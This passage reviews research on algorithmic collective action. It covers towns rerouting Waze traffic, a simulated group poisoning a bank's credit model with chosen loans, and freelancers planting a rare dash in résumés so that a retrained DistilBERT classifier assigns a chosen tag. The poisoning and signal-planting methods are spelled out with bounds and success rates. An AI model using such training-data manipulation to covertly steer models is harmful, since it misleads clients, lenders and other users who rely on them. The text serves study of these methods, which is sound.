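- choose the segments with the smallest total cost,
- so that every route from a to b takes at least t*, the time by highway.

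Mathematicians call this problem shortest-path network interdiction. It is a version of the general POT problem in which the town's benefit is all or nothing, so the plan fails if the app sends any cars through town.

In an invented example, the highway takes 5 minutes and two other routes run through town. Both begin on Mill Street, which takes 2 minutes. One then follows Oak Street for 2 minutes, and the other follows Hill Street for 2.4 minutes.

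| Change | Route by Oak Street | Route by Hill Street | Does the app divert cars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 min | 4.4 min | Yes |
| Mill Street takes 75% longer | 5.5 min | 5.9 min | No |
| Mill Street takes 25% longer | 4.5 min | 4.9 min | Yes, by both routes |
| All three streets take 25% longer | 5.0 min | 5.5 min | No |

If the town can add 75% to a street's travel time, it needs to change only Mill Street, because every route uses it. If it can add only 25%, it has to slow all three streets, and even then the Oak Street route only just matches the highway's travel time. Slowing Mill Street alone by 25% would be the worst choice, because residents would lose half a minute on every trip along it and the through traffic would keep coming.

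The model is crude in that it either slows a street by the full amount or leaves it alone. In the example, adding 50% to Mill Street would have been enough, since the Oak Street route would then take exactly 5 minutes.

A real town has far too many routes to check one at a time. The researchers avoid this by giving every junction a number, π, which works like a clock reading. Along a segment from junction x to junction y, the reading may rise by no more than the time the segment takes:

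π(y) − π(x) ≤ t(x, y) + μ(x, y) · Δt(x, y)

Here t is the segment's normal travel time, Δt is the time that slowing it would add, and μ is 1 if the town slows the segment and 0 if it doesn't. Adding up these limits along any route shows that the total rise from a to b can't exceed that route's travel time. If the computer finds readings that rise by at least t* between a and b, no route is quicker than the highway.

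For example, with Mill Street slowed by 75%, the readings can be 0 at the entry, 3.5 at the end of Mill Street and 5.5 at the exit. The rise of 5.5 minutes exceeds the required 5. The computer has to satisfy one condition per segment instead of one per route, and a standard solver can then search for the cheapest plan.

### Results for Leonia and Lieusaint

Kulynych and colleagues took their street maps from OpenStreetMap. They estimated travel times from each segment's length and type, assuming 25 mph on residential streets, and used Google Maps to work out the delay at junctions. The results are simulated, and no town had changed its streets to test them.

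Leonia's map has 251 junctions and 661 segments, and crossing the town normally takes 4 minutes. If the town changes nothing, the simulated app starts diverting cars through it when highway traffic slows to about 31 mph. If the town can add up to 25% to the travel time on each segment, it can keep those cars out until highway traffic slows to 26 mph. With a limit of 75%, it can keep them out until traffic slows to 19 mph.

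Lieusaint, a town about 40 km south of Paris, is larger, with 645 junctions and 1,248 segments. Crossing it takes 7 minutes, so diversion begins only when the highway has slowed to 16 mph. With a limit of 75%, the town could avoid diverted traffic until the highway speed fell below 10 mph. The researchers also found a solution for Fremont, California, which has 19,313 segments, so the method can handle a large town.

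To measure how much the changes slowed residents down, the researchers calculated the quickest trip between every pair of points in town and compared the average before and after. The plans that kept traffic out at the lowest highway speeds added the most time. The 75% limit slowed residents much more than the smaller limits did, and the changes slowed people more in Lieusaint than in Leonia.

The method minimises the length of road the town alters, not this loss, and a short street may be the one that residents use most. In the invented example, someone who drives along Mill Street twice every working day would lose 3 minutes a day, or about 12 hours a year. The through traffic might have delayed her by more than that, but the town would need to ask residents before choosing the plan.

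### What happens when towns slow their streets

Since losing in court, Leonia has turned to slowing and managing traffic. Ziegler (2024), in *Mayor Ziegler's Update July 11, 2024*, told residents that the town could not prevent through traffic and should manage the symptoms instead. The county sent officers to keep junctions clear. The mayor also wanted help with policing costs from the Port Authority, which by his estimate collects more than $6 million a day from vehicles crossing the bridge. A month later, a town committee recommended making two streets one-way, partly to stop drivers from using one of them to avoid bridge traffic (Ziegler (2024), in *Mayor Bill Ziegler’s Leonia Status Report for August 6, 2024*).

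The town has also installed speed humps. According to *Leonia Mayor Bill Ziegler's Status Report* (Ziegler, 2026), police measured traffic before and after, and speeds fell by about 5 to 6 mph on five stretches of road but by only about 1 mph on a sixth street, Wood Terrace. If drivers had been doing 25 mph, a drop of 5 to 6 mph would add 25% to 32% to their travel time. Real humps may therefore come close to the smallest change in the simulations, though the effect over a whole street is probably smaller, since drivers can speed up again between humps.

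Slower traffic is safer, but there isn't necessarily less of it. Police recorded both the number of cars and their speed, but the mayor reported only the speeds. Two months later he wrote that new data left no doubt that traffic had increased in one part of town (Ziegler (2026), in *Mayor Bill Ziegler's Monthly Leonia Status Report*). Residents of three streets there had complained to the council. One of those streets, Grandview Terrace, was among those where humps had reduced speeds.

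Collegeville, Pennsylvania, had a similar result on Park Avenue. After the borough installed speed pillows, a kind of speed hump, the average speed fell from 30 to 21 mph. That would add 43% to the travel time, but the number of cars still rose. These figures are preliminary, and the borough compared them with counts from the spring, so the season may explain part of the increase.

Neither town used the method, so neither case refutes it. Leonia is placing humps where its data suggest they will be most useful, mainly for safety. The model predicts that slowing a few streets will divert traffic only if every route through town becomes slower than the highway. Still, the two cases show that a large drop in speed on one street does not guarantee fewer cars.

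Outside influences make it harder to tell whether a town's measures reduced traffic. In spring 2025 Leonia had unusually light traffic, which Ziegler (2025), in *Mayor Bill Ziegler's Status Update*, attributed to the season and possibly to New York's new congestion charge. A town that had installed speed humps that winter might easily have concluded that they had caused the lighter traffic.

Lieusaint has tried to influence the app more directly. *Mayor in bid to outsmart Waze to relieve congestion in his town*, a short item in the company magazine The Agility Effect, reports that the mayor was installing an unnecessary set of traffic lights at the edge of town and creating one-way streets, but it gives no results. New York City is planning a stronger measure around a school in Greenpoint, Brooklyn. Its transportation department intends to keep through traffic off Driggs Street with diverters,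 which are barriers that force cars to turn off a street (Duggan, 2026, *DOT Lays Groundwork for Low-Traffic Neighborhood Around Greenpoint School*). A diverter removes a connection from the routing graph, so it works however slow the alternatives are.

### Where the traffic goes

Cars that an app no longer sends through one town have to take other roads, and Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that their plan would probably shift the harm to other places. Their calculation covers only the one town, so a plan that sends every car through a neighbouring village counts as a complete success.

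The best evidence on this kind of displacement comes from Paris, which in 2016 closed the Voie Georges Pompidou, a one-way expressway through the centre. Bou Sleiman (2024) used road sensors to compare traffic by direction and time of day. Average speeds fell by more than 15% on nearby central streets and on the southern ring road, which was already congested. Taking account of where people live, the study found that the closure increased overall exposure to nitrogen dioxide, a pollutant in exhaust fumes.

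An expressway carries far more traffic than a residential street, so the size of the effect in Paris is a poor guide to the effect in Leonia. The mechanism is more relevant, because Bou Sleiman found that the changes fitted a model in which drivers choose the shortest route, which is close to the graph method's assumption about Waze.

Displaced cars may also come back to town. Each calculation uses a fixed highway time, but drivers who stay on the highway make that trip slower. In the invented example, slowing Mill Street raised the quickest town route to 5.5 minutes. If the displaced cars lengthened the highway trip from 5 minutes to 5.6, the app would start sending drivers through town again. A town would need to plan around the highway time after the change.

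New Jersey law requires a town to notify its neighbours before it adopts a traffic rule that affects their roads, and Leonia did this with its replacement ordinances. The requirement doesn't let the neighbours block the rule, however. A regional plan could take into account the harm to all the towns, and in 2024 Ziegler was arranging to meet the mayor of Englewood and other local mayors to coordinate their responses.

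Even a well-chosen plan would help on moderately busy days but fail when highway traffic stops. If Leonia can add at most 75% to the time on any segment, a 4-minute route can never take longer than 7 minutes, and a driver facing a half-hour queue will still save time by leaving the highway. Kulynych and colleagues concede this limit. It is serious for Leonia because 17 lanes of traffic converge into 9 at the bridge, and any problem there spills into the town (Ziegler (2024), in *Mayor Ziegler's Update*).

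The method also needs someone with authority over the roads. Leonia acted from below in relation to Waze, but it could pass ordinances, rebuild streets and pay lawyers for four years. The residents of Grandview Terrace can't install a speed hump themselves, so they have to persuade the council.

Kulynych and colleagues list one option that needs no such authority. It comes from security research and uses simulated devices to make a road look congested so that Waze avoids it. A single person could do this, but it would mislead every driver who relies on the app and move the traffic onto other residents' streets.

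Towns are also limited in how they can slow their streets. New Jersey towns can generally change speed limits without state approval, but Bariso applied a definition that counts any traffic rule within 500 feet of a state highway as affecting that highway. Leonia would probably need permission to slow the streets that meet Grand Avenue, as it did to close them. Its speed humps are already the largest that state law allows.

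## Borrowers and a credit-scoring model

When a bank keeps retraining its model on data from its own borrowers, people who can afford to borrow can influence the model. Kulynych and colleagues tested this idea in a simulation published in 2020, which involved no real bank or borrowers. A computer chose loans for a collective, a group of people acting together, to take out and repay so that the retrained model would accept poorer applicants it had wrongly refused.

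This is a training-time action. Security researchers call adding such data "poisoning" because attackers usually do it to make a model less accurate. Here the purpose is to reduce the model's errors for one group.

### How a repaid loan changes someone else's score

The simulated bank uses logistic regression, a simple model that assigns points to each attribute of an application, adds them up and converts the total into a chance of repayment. In an invented example, an applicant with a steady job and a nearly empty account wants a loan to buy furniture. The bank lends if the total is above zero, which corresponds to a chance of repayment above 50%.

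| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Steady job | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| Nearly empty account | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Loan is for furniture | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Total | −0.3 | +0.1 |
| Predicted chance of repayment | 43% | 52% |

The bank refuses her at first. Members of the collective have steady jobs and more in their accounts, so they score +0.7 for the same loan and the bank accepts them. They buy furniture and repay. When the bank retrains, furniture loans look safer, and the applicant's total rises above zero although nothing about her has changed. (Retraining would normally shift the other points a little too.)

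Everyone else with her profile now passes too. If the original 43% was accurate, nine of 21 such applicants would repay and 12 would default. The bank had been wrong to reject the nine and right to reject the 12, but it can't tell them apart, so it now accepts all 21.

### The objective and the choice of loans

The collective wants to make this quantity as small as possible:

J(θ′) = Σ L(x, y; θ′) + λR(θ′)

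As in the general two-level problem, θ′ stands for the bank's settings after the collective has acted. Each x is an application, and y is whether the borrower repaid. L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicted that outcome. With the usual loss for logistic regression, a person who would repay contributes 0.85 when her predicted chance of repaying is 43% and 0.64 when it is 52%. The sum covers only the target group, which Kulynych and colleagues define as people with little money in their accounts whom the bank wrongly refused.

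R restrains side effects. It is meant to grow as the retrained model departs from the bank's earlier decisions about its past applicants, and λ sets its weight. The paper prints R with a minus sign, which would reward such departures and is probably a mistake. The researchers tried values of 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for λ and got the best results with 0.5. R penalizes every changed decision, whether the newly accepted person would repay or default, so it protects the bank only crudely.

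The collective may add at most n loans. The bank's current model must accept each one, and the collective must have a member who fits the profile.

Testing every combination would take far too long, because there are about 10²³ ways to choose ten loans from 1,000 candidates. The researchers therefore used a greedy method, which ranks the candidates individually. For each candidate, the computer adds the loan to the bank's records, retrains the model, calculates J and removes the loan. It then selects the n loans with the lowest J. This requires only one retraining per candidate, but it can miss effects that appear only in combination, because it never tests the chosen loans together.

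### What ten loans did

The researchers used a public set of 1,000 German credit records, in which 70% of the borrowers had repaid. They trained the bank's model on 800 records and tested it on the other 200, where it was right 75.5% of the time. A bank that approved everyone would have been right about 70% of the time, so the model was only modestly useful to begin with.

The researchers created candidate loans by taking loans that people outside the target group had repaid and generating every possible variation of the attributes a borrower could change. The simulation treated these invented loans as repaid too.

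Adding ten loans, equal to 1.25% of the training data, reduced the number of false negatives in the target group by nine. In a harder test, repeated ten times, the researchers also added 10 or 50 randomly chosen loans to represent other people borrowing before the bank retrained. The reduction fell to seven. False negatives among everyone else did not change on average.

False positives, the loans granted to people who would default, went up, and the rise steepened sharply at the seventh added loan, when the additions began to change the model's setting for loan purpose. That setting affects everyone who borrows for the same purpose, as the points for furniture did in the invented example. A collective that stopped at six loans would have avoided the steepest part of the rise but would also have helped fewer people. It could instead increase λ, with much the same drawback.

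The records are a weak basis for predicting what would happen at a bank today. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the data, they date from 1973 to 1975 and contain a far higher share of bad loans than the bank had, because the compilers oversampled defaults. It also reports severe errors in the descriptions of the data in the widely used earlier version, which the simulation appears to have used. A model can still find patterns in mislabelled categories, but if the labels for account balances are wrong, the target group may not be the poorer applicants the researchers had in mind.

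The simulated collective also had information that a real one would lack. Everyone in the German records had received a loan, so the researchers could see which of the people their model refused had in fact repaid. When a real bank refuses applicants, there is no loan for them to repay, so a collective would have to guess which of them deserved one.

### Who pays

Kulynych and colleagues acknowledge that the method shifts harm to the bank, which lends more money to people who can't repay. Suppose the bank in the invented example earns €100 on each repaid loan and loses €500 on each default. If it accepts all 21 applicants, it gains €900 from the nine who repay and loses €6,000 on the 12 who don't.

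A bank can probably bear such a loss more easily than a poor household can bear being refused a loan, but it may eventually shift the burden to other borrowers by raising interest rates for everyone or requiring a higher score. The researchers warn that a bank's attempts to counter the effect could do social harm over time. Defaulting also harms the people who default, since they may face fees and find it harder to borrow again.

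The bank can also reasonably complain about its data. The collective chose its loans for their effect on the model, and in the invented example those loans turned an accurate estimate of 43% into an inaccurate one of 52%, even though every added loan and repayment was real and nobody lied on an application. The nine good borrowers can fairly answer that the bank refused them because of what other people did.

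The members of the collective pay interest on money they may not need. A €2,000 loan at 10%, repaid monthly over a year, costs about €110 in interest, so ten loans would cost roughly €1,100. The members gain nothing directly, because the people newly accepted are outside the collective. If a member loses her job and defaults, her record may also make the model less likely to accept the people the collective is trying to help.

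### Trying it on a real lender

Ten loans would affect a model much less if the lender had more records. If the lender had a million and the collective still needed to supply 1.25% of them, its members would have to take out 12,500 loans and pay about €1.4 million in interest. The share needed might be quite different for another model. The collective would also have to wait for members to repay and for the lender to retrain its model on the results.

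The method assumes that the collective has the bank's training data and can work out how the model would change. Kulynych and colleagues defend this assumption by citing research in which poisoning designed for one model often worked on another, especially when the models were simple. An approximate copy of the bank's model is therefore useful, but the collective would still need enough loan records to build one.

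Later work suggests a group may need less information than this. *Fairness for the People, by the People* (Ben-Dov, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) studies members of a minority who change the outcome labels in their own data so that a model treats the minority more fairly. One method estimates which members would have had a good outcome if they had belonged to the majority, and changes their labels first. With data on only ten majority members, it achieved about the same balance of fairness and accuracy as with full data, though it sometimes needed more label changes. Past a certain number of changes, unfairness began to rise again.

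Ben-Dov and colleagues used data on subjects such as income and criminal justice, not on loans. They suggest credit scoring as a possible use, in which people who have never borrowed would report paid rent and utility bills as repaid loans. This would cost much less than borrowing, but the group would need the lender's cooperation, because the lender would have to accept such bills as evidence. If the lender had not agreed to this, reporting rent as a loan would be a false statement.

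Finding the right members may be harder than finding the data. Members must resemble the people the bank refuses, yet be able to get a loan and repay it. Kulynych and colleagues assume the collective is diverse enough, which they call idealistic. They note that people already take out loans to improve their own credit scores, but that is more attractive because the borrower who pays the interest gets the benefit.

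As of December 2026, there appears to be no published case of borrowers retraining a real lender's model in this way, and no study from 2025 or 2026 testing the method on a working lender.

The nearest real practice is "piggybacking" in the United States, which changes a person's own record but not what the model learns. For a fee, a company adds an applicant to a stranger's well-kept credit card account as an authorised user, who may use the account without being liable for its debts. The account's good history then appears on the applicant's record. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) reports that applicants pay $1,000 to $2,000 for this, and cites an estimate that one such account moves 28% of borrowers with poor ("subprime") scores into a higher band.

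FICO, which develops the scores many American lenders use, announced in 2007 that its next model would ignore authorised-user accounts. This would have stopped piggybacking, in which borrowers raise their scores by being added to someone else's account. Critics warned that the change might break a rule requiring lenders to consider accounts that spouses share, and FICO reduced the accounts' weight instead. *Credit Where None Is Due?*, by the Federal Reserve economists Avery, Brevoort and Canner (2010), found that ignoring the accounts would have made almost no difference to overall accuracy, but would have made scores significantly less accurate for people with two or fewer accounts of their own, who can also gain most from piggybacking. A provider that defends itself against piggybacking can therefore hurt applicants with short credit histories who never tried it.

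Lenders are also developing technical defences. *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) examines one for peer-to-peer lending, where individuals fund other people's loans. The defence is to train the model on deliberately altered inputs so that similar alterations affect it less. This would probably work better against a manipulated application than against a collective's loans, which the borrowers really took out and repaid. A lender might still notice an unusual cluster of these loans and leave it out of the training data.

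### When a loan does harm

The simulation treats every wrongly refused applicant as better off with a loan. Kulynych and colleagues call this view naïve, because a lender that sets prices by risk charges its poorest customers most. Helping more of them borrow may be "predatory inclusion". The sociologists Seamster and Charron-Chénier use this term in *Predatory Inclusion and Education Debt* for offering Black households services they need on exploitative terms that reduce or cancel the long-term benefit. They study student debt, which grew faster among Black Americans than among white Americans, a gap that differences in education did not explain.

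Housing is a harsher example. For decades, American lenders avoided Black neighbourhoods, a practice called redlining. Lenders later flooded the same areas with bad loans, and those areas suffered the worst of the 2008 foreclosures, according to *Redlining, Predatory Inclusion, and Housing Segregation*, a book review from the African American Intellectual History Society. Counting false negatives would have revealed the redlining but not the bad loans.

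High interest rates can also cause borrowers to default. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of how predictions change what they predict, describes a bank that charges more to customers it considers risky, which makes them more likely to default. Whether an applicant "would repay" therefore depends partly on the loan's terms. In the simulation, however, borrowers have the same outcome whatever the bank charges. If a collective's loans also lowered the rate that poorer applicants pay, some who would have defaulted might repay, and the rise in false positives would be smaller than in the simulation.

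Other evidence favours wider access. *Digital credit access boosts financial well-being, study finds* (Adar, 2025) describes research in which borrowers approved at random for digital loans later had higher incomes, better job prospects and more money in their mobile accounts. Because approval was random, this is stronger evidence than comparing people a lender chose with people it refused, although the borrowers reported the outcomes themselves. According to a research brief in UCLA Anderson Review, a large online lender in India approved significantly fewer loans after privacy rules reduced the data it could use, and poorer and first-time borrowers were among those most likely to lose out. Borrowers who get a first loan and repay it build a record that can later help them borrow from a mainstream bank.

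Lenders can sometimes widen access without the losses seen in the simulation. Jagtiani, Lemieux and Goldstein (2025) found that American banks working with financial technology firms gave higher credit card limits to people with low or missing scores. Default rates fell among the riskier borrowers who had no score. Better information about each person may let a bank tell the nine good borrowers from the 12 bad ones, which a collective can't do by adding loans.

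These findings don't show whether the nine people accepted in the simulation would be better off, because that depends on the price of the loan and what they needed it for. The German records show whether a borrower kept to the contract, which is how the bank measures success. If a borrower skipped meals to make the payments, her loan still counts as good, and refusing her would be a false negative.

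## Freelancers and a résumé classifier

The loan simulation showed how ten chosen loans could change one small model, but it gave no general rule for how many people a collective needs. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues derived such a rule in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (2023) and tested it on freelancers' résumés. Most later work on algorithmic collective action starts from their mathematics.

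Many freelancers find work through online platforms that use classifiers to tag each résumé with skills such as "web developer". A freelancer with the wrong tags may not appear when a client searches. If she rewords her own résumé, she has almost no effect on what the classifier learns from tens of thousands of others. In a collective, the members agree on a change, such as inserting a particular symbol, and all make it before the platform next trains its classifier. The platform then trains on a mixture:

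P = αP* + (1 − α)P₀

Here α is the collective's share of the data, P* describes its altered records, and P₀ describes the data as they would have been without the collective's action. Like the borrowers, the collective acts at training time, but its members alter records they already have, so they pay no interest.

### Planting a signal

Hardt and colleagues call the agreed change a signal. Each member adds the signal to her résumé and gives the résumé the tag the collective has chosen. The collective wants the retrained classifier to give that tag to any résumé with the signal. Success, S(α), is the probability that the classifier does so when a randomly chosen person adds the signal.

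In an invented example, a platform trains a classifier on 25,000 résumés, and 100 of them (0.4%) belong to a collective that wants the tag "software developer". The collective's signal also occurs by chance in one in every 1,000 other résumés, or about 25. Of those 25, 85% have some other tag and 5% have "software developer". The difference of 80 percentage points amounts to 20 résumés' worth of evidence against the collective, compared with 100 in its favour. Since 20 is a fifth of 100, the theoretical guarantee is a success rate of at least 80%, provided the classifier uses its data as well as possible.

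The general bound also allows for a classifier that falls short of this:

S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − α)/α) · Δ · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

- ξ is the share of ordinary records that already carry the signal, so a smaller ξ means a rarer signal.
- Δ is the largest lead that any other tag has over the chosen one among ordinary records with the signal.
- ε is the classifier's error. The classifier must be the best possible one for some set of data that differs from the real training data by at most ε.

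The guarantee falls short of 100% even when members outnumber their opponents, because résumés differ in other ways too. Among some kinds of résumé, the ordinary examples may still be in the majority. (Later papers print the error term differently, but the versions agree when ε is zero.)

With Δ at 0.8 and ε at 0.05, the formula gives these minimum success rates for the same platform:

| Members | Share of data | Signal in 1 of 1,000 ordinary résumés | Signal in 1 of 10,000 |
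|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.1% | 15% | 87% |
| 125 | 0.5% | 79% | 93% |
| 250 | 1% | 87% | 94% |

Making the signal ten times rarer raises the guarantee as much as recruiting ten times as many members, so a collective should look for a rarer signal before it recruits more people. Neither can raise the guarantee above about 95% here, because the classifier's own error accounts for the remaining five points.

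The same formula gives the critical mass, the smallest share that reaches a chosen success rate. For 80% success, the collective needs at most 135 members with the more common signal and 14 with the rarer one, so a smaller group might succeed.

Members may not be able to choose their own tags, for instance if the platform's staff assign them. In that case only the people who already have the chosen tag add the signal, and everyone else leaves their résumé alone. The bound becomes

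S(α) ≥ 1 − ((1 − p)/(pα)) · ξ − ε/(1 − ε)

where p is the lowest probability of the chosen tag for any kind of résumé. With a collective of 1%, a signal in one of 10,000 ordinary résumés and no classifier error, the guarantee is 91% if p is 10% but only 1% if p is 1%. This strategy struggles when the rest of a résumé makes another tag almost certain. It also has an awkward feature in common with the loan simulation, since the members who do the work already have the result they are trying to obtain for others.

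### Erasing a signal

A collective may instead want the classifier to ignore something, such as a freelancer's age or the length of a video. Members leave their records as they are but change each label to the one that would be most likely without that information. Success is the share of people who get the same result with and without it.

Hardt and colleagues prove that

S(α) ≥ 1 − (2(1 − α)/α) · τ − ε/(1 − ε)

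where τ measures how much the information changes the probabilities of the labels, on average. If τ is 0.05 and the classifier makes no error of its own, a collective with half the data is sure of 90% success and one with a fifth is sure of 60%. At 5% the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. A planted signal can be so rare that it meets no opposition, but a collective that wants to erase one has to outweigh a pattern that runs through everyone else's records.

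Members also need to know what the labels would look like without the information, and no single user has enough data to work that out. By pooling their records, they can estimate it. This benefit of acting together is separate from the greater influence of a larger group.

Ben-Dov and colleagues studied a similar case, in which members of a minority changed the labels in their own records to make a model fairer. Suppose 60% of the majority in a training set have the label "suitable", but only 40% of an equally qualified minority of 200 do. The minority has 80 such labels and needs 120 to match the majority's rate, so 40 people have to change theirs. A random half of the minority would be enough to do this, because about 60 of those 100 people have the unfavourable label. If all 60 changed their labels, the minority's rate would rise to 70%, 10 points above the majority's. This probably explains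 why too many changes made the model less fair again in the study.

### What fewer than 125 résumés did

The researchers tested both versions of planting on 29,783 résumés from a large freelance platform, using 25,000 for training and 4,783 for testing. For the classifier, they took DistilBERT, a small language model already trained on general text, and trained it further to choose among ten information-technology skills. Its accuracy was about 97% when each skill is counted as a separate yes-or-no question. They trained models more than 2,000 times.

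Their signal was a small dash that did not otherwise appear in the résumés. They inserted it after every 20 words. After training, they put the dash into every test résumé and counted how often the classifier included the chosen tag among its predictions and how often it ranked that tag first.

Hardt and colleagues report that when members changed both text and tag, the collective consistently controlled the result with well under 0.5% of the data, or fewer than 125 résumés. When members could change only the text, the collective needed about 10% of the people who already had the chosen tag. That was roughly 1% of all résumés when the tag was database administrator, 2% when it was web developer and 5% when it was software developer, which applied to half the résumés. Even then, the classifier reliably included the tag but did not reliably rank it first.

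According to the theory, that failure was due to a small p. To test this, the researchers gave random tags to some of the training résumés, which made every tag possible for every kind of résumé. Even a small proportion of random tags greatly improved the text-only strategy. Mislabeled training data therefore helps a collective. Thorough training also helps, since both strategies did worse when the researchers stopped training early. This fits the bound, in which a larger ε lowers the guarantee, and it means that a more accurate classifier is easier to steer. Placing the dashes every 10 words or every 50 made little difference.

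The experiments measured how well a collective could control a classifier, not whether it could repair a harm. The dash went into every test résumé, so near-perfect success means that the classifier tagged people with no database experience as database administrators. On a real platform, clients would soon stop trusting the tag, and the freelancers who had earned it would lose the most. A collective with a genuine complaint would want the tag only for people the classifier had wrongly passed over. The theory allows for narrower aims like this, such as helping a vulnerable group, but the experiments did not test them.

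### Withholding data instead

Earlier research on users' power over models concentrated on taking data away. In 2019 Nicholas Vincent, Brent Hecht and Shilad Sen simulated "data strikes", in which users withhold or delete their data so that a company's recommendations get worse. Vincent and others later widened the idea to "data leverage", which covers reducing, stopping, redirecting or manipulating the data people contribute. The Facebook users who logged out for a week used the simplest form of data leverage.

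The mixture formula shows why a strike needs so many more people than a planted signal. If 5,000 of the 25,000 freelancers withdraw at random, the remaining 20,000 résumés have nearly the same proportions of skills and symbols as before, and a classifier trained on them will behave nearly the same. The strikers do damage only if the platform is short of data or if their résumés contain something the others lack. By contrast, 125 people who add the same unusual symbol create a pattern that nobody else's records contradict.

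A strike puts pressure on the company and can concern anything from pay to privacy. A planted signal gets its result directly but can only change the classifier's output, so a tag would not help freelancers who object to a platform's fees.

### Members who make mistakes

The first experiments assumed that every member follows the instructions exactly. In *Sync or Sink*, Karan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) repeated the résumé task with members who make mistakes. They trained on 20,000 résumés, used a curly bracket after every 20 words as the signal, and ran each condition 15 times. In some runs careless members inserted the wrong symbol, and in others they put the right one in arbitrary places. In some cases these members also gave their résumés a random tag.

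A collective with 0.5% of the data, or 100 résumés, succeeded almost every time when nobody made a mistake. As the share of members who got both the symbol and the tag wrong rose towards half, its success rate fell below 60%. When members got only the symbol wrong, its success rate fell only slightly. Using a wrong symbol did more harm than misplacing the right one, so organisers should worry more about which symbol members insert than where they put it.

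A collective with 0.25% of the data and a 10% error rate did better than one with 0.5% and a 40% error rate. About 45 members of the smaller collective followed the instructions, compared with about 60 in the larger one, so the larger collective's other 40 members must have done active damage. Organisers who recruit people faster than anyone can teach them may therefore weaken their campaign.

Karan and colleagues model mistakes by treating careless members as a second group. The damage this group does depends on its size relative to the careful group, how often its records contain the careful group's signal, and how strongly the two groups' tags disagree. The same model applies to an infiltrator or to a separate collective unaware of the first.

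### Collectives that meet in the same data

In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when two collectives try to influence the same résumé classifier. Each planted its own symbol in the résumés for a tag of its choice. Either collective could reach nearly 100% success alone, but when both acted at the same time, their success could fall to about 25%.

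Two groups that use the same symbol for different tags will obviously conflict, but the results were surprising when both the symbols and the tags were different. Some pairs of symbols helped each other, mainly when few people took part, while another pair interfered badly. The characters in that pair appeared nowhere in the original résumés, which should have made them ideal according to the earlier theory. They interfered because a program called a tokenizer converts text into numbered units before the language model processes it, and this tokenizer gave both characters the same number. The classifier therefore received the same signal from both collectives, paired with conflicting tags. One collective needed nearly twice as many members as the other to achieve its goal.

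A signal therefore has to be rare in the form the model receives, which an outsider may not know. When the two collectives used different symbols to get the same tag, neither lost much.

The researchers found a similar pattern in film recommendations. They used a public set of 100,000 ratings to simulate groups of 10, 20 or 50 people who gave certain films the highest or lowest possible rating. Two groups promoting films helped each other, as did two groups trying to demote films. A group promoting films and a group demoting others hindered each other, even though the researchers had chosen the two groups to have very different tastes. A group's size mattered much more than how alike its members were.

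With more than two groups, the possible combinations soon become too many to test. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2025) derived a lower bound that holds for any number of groups and subtracts a further penalty for competition. If the classifier makes no error, the penalty is the share of other groups' records that carry a group's signal, multiplied by the combined size of the groups with different goals and divided by the group's own size. Suppose a group has 1% of the data, and rivals with 2% use its signal in a tenth of their records. The lower bound then drops by 0.1 × 2, or 20 percentage points. The drop is only 10 points if half the rivals adopt the group's goal, or if the group recruits enough members to double its size.

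Their example is a hypothetical city that uses a classifier to decide whether each neighbourhood gets street trees, cool roofs or cooling centres. Several residents' associations edit their records to get what they think their area needs. The associations' overall success depends on how it is measured. If three associations of equal size have success rates of 90%, 90% and 30%, the average is 70%, but the stricter measure, which counts only the worst-off group, gives 30%.

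A collective seldom knows what the others are doing. A second paper by Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, gives bounds that each group can calculate from its own records, whether it knows nothing about the others or has some summary of their plans. The bounds held for classifiers trained on synthetic and US Census data, but they are less reassuring for small groups. By the standard formula the paper uses for sampling error, a proportion estimated from 100 members' records may be off by about 12 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with about one point for 10,000 members. A hundred people therefore can't be sure beforehand that they can steer a classifier, though they may well be enough to do so.

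### Training with differential privacy

Providers can also weaken a collective, sometimes without intending to. Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can affect the result of a calculation. For training, it means that the probability of ending up with any given model must be almost the same whether or not her record is in the data. More exactly,

Pr(result with her record) ≤ eᵇ · Pr(result without it) + δ

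and the same must hold with the two swapped. The privacy budget, b, sets the strength of the protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. (The literature writes ε for b, but that letter already stands for classifier error here.) With a budget of 1, her record can multiply the probability of a result by at most about 2.7. With a budget of 15, the factor is over three million, which is a very weak promise.

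*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) examines how private training affects collectives. In ordinary training, the computer works out how to adjust the model to fit each record better, then makes the average adjustment for a batch of records. The usual private method first shrinks any record's adjustment that exceeds a set size, which is called clipping, and then adds random noise to the total.

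Clipping matters because a collective often relies on records that pull the model strongly towards its target. An earlier result by Hardt and colleagues, for simpler models, relates the strength of that pull to the share of the data the collective needs. If ordinary data pull the model away from the target with an average strength of 1, and members' records can pull towards it with a strength of 9, the collective needs 1/(1 + 9), or 10% of the data, to hold the model there. If clipping cut the members' pull to 3 and left the rest unchanged, the collective would need 25%. The noise makes it even harder to keep the model there.

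Solanki and colleagues tested how privacy affects a collective's success, using the résumés, handwritten digits, small photographs and a bank's marketing records. They used six privacy budgets from 1 to 15 and trained a model three times for each combination of budget and collective size. On all four datasets, a collective had to be larger to succeed when privacy was stronger.

However, privacy did not stop large collectives. The formal guarantee covers one person and weakens quickly for groups. With a privacy budget of 1, ten people acting together can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of about 22,000.

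The researchers conclude that a company can't use privacy to shut out collectives without making its own model uncompetitive. Their accuracy figures support this for only some of the data:

| Data | No privacy | Budget of 15 | Budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 86% | 61% | 44% |
| Résumés | 96% | 86% | 86% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 97% | 95% |
| Bank marketing | 82% | 82% | 80% |

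For photographs the price is ruinous. For the bank it is two points at most, which a company might gladly pay to be rid of a troublesome group. The résumé platform would lose ten points by adopting privacy at all, but could then tighten it at no further cost. (These figures are for a middling level of clipping.)

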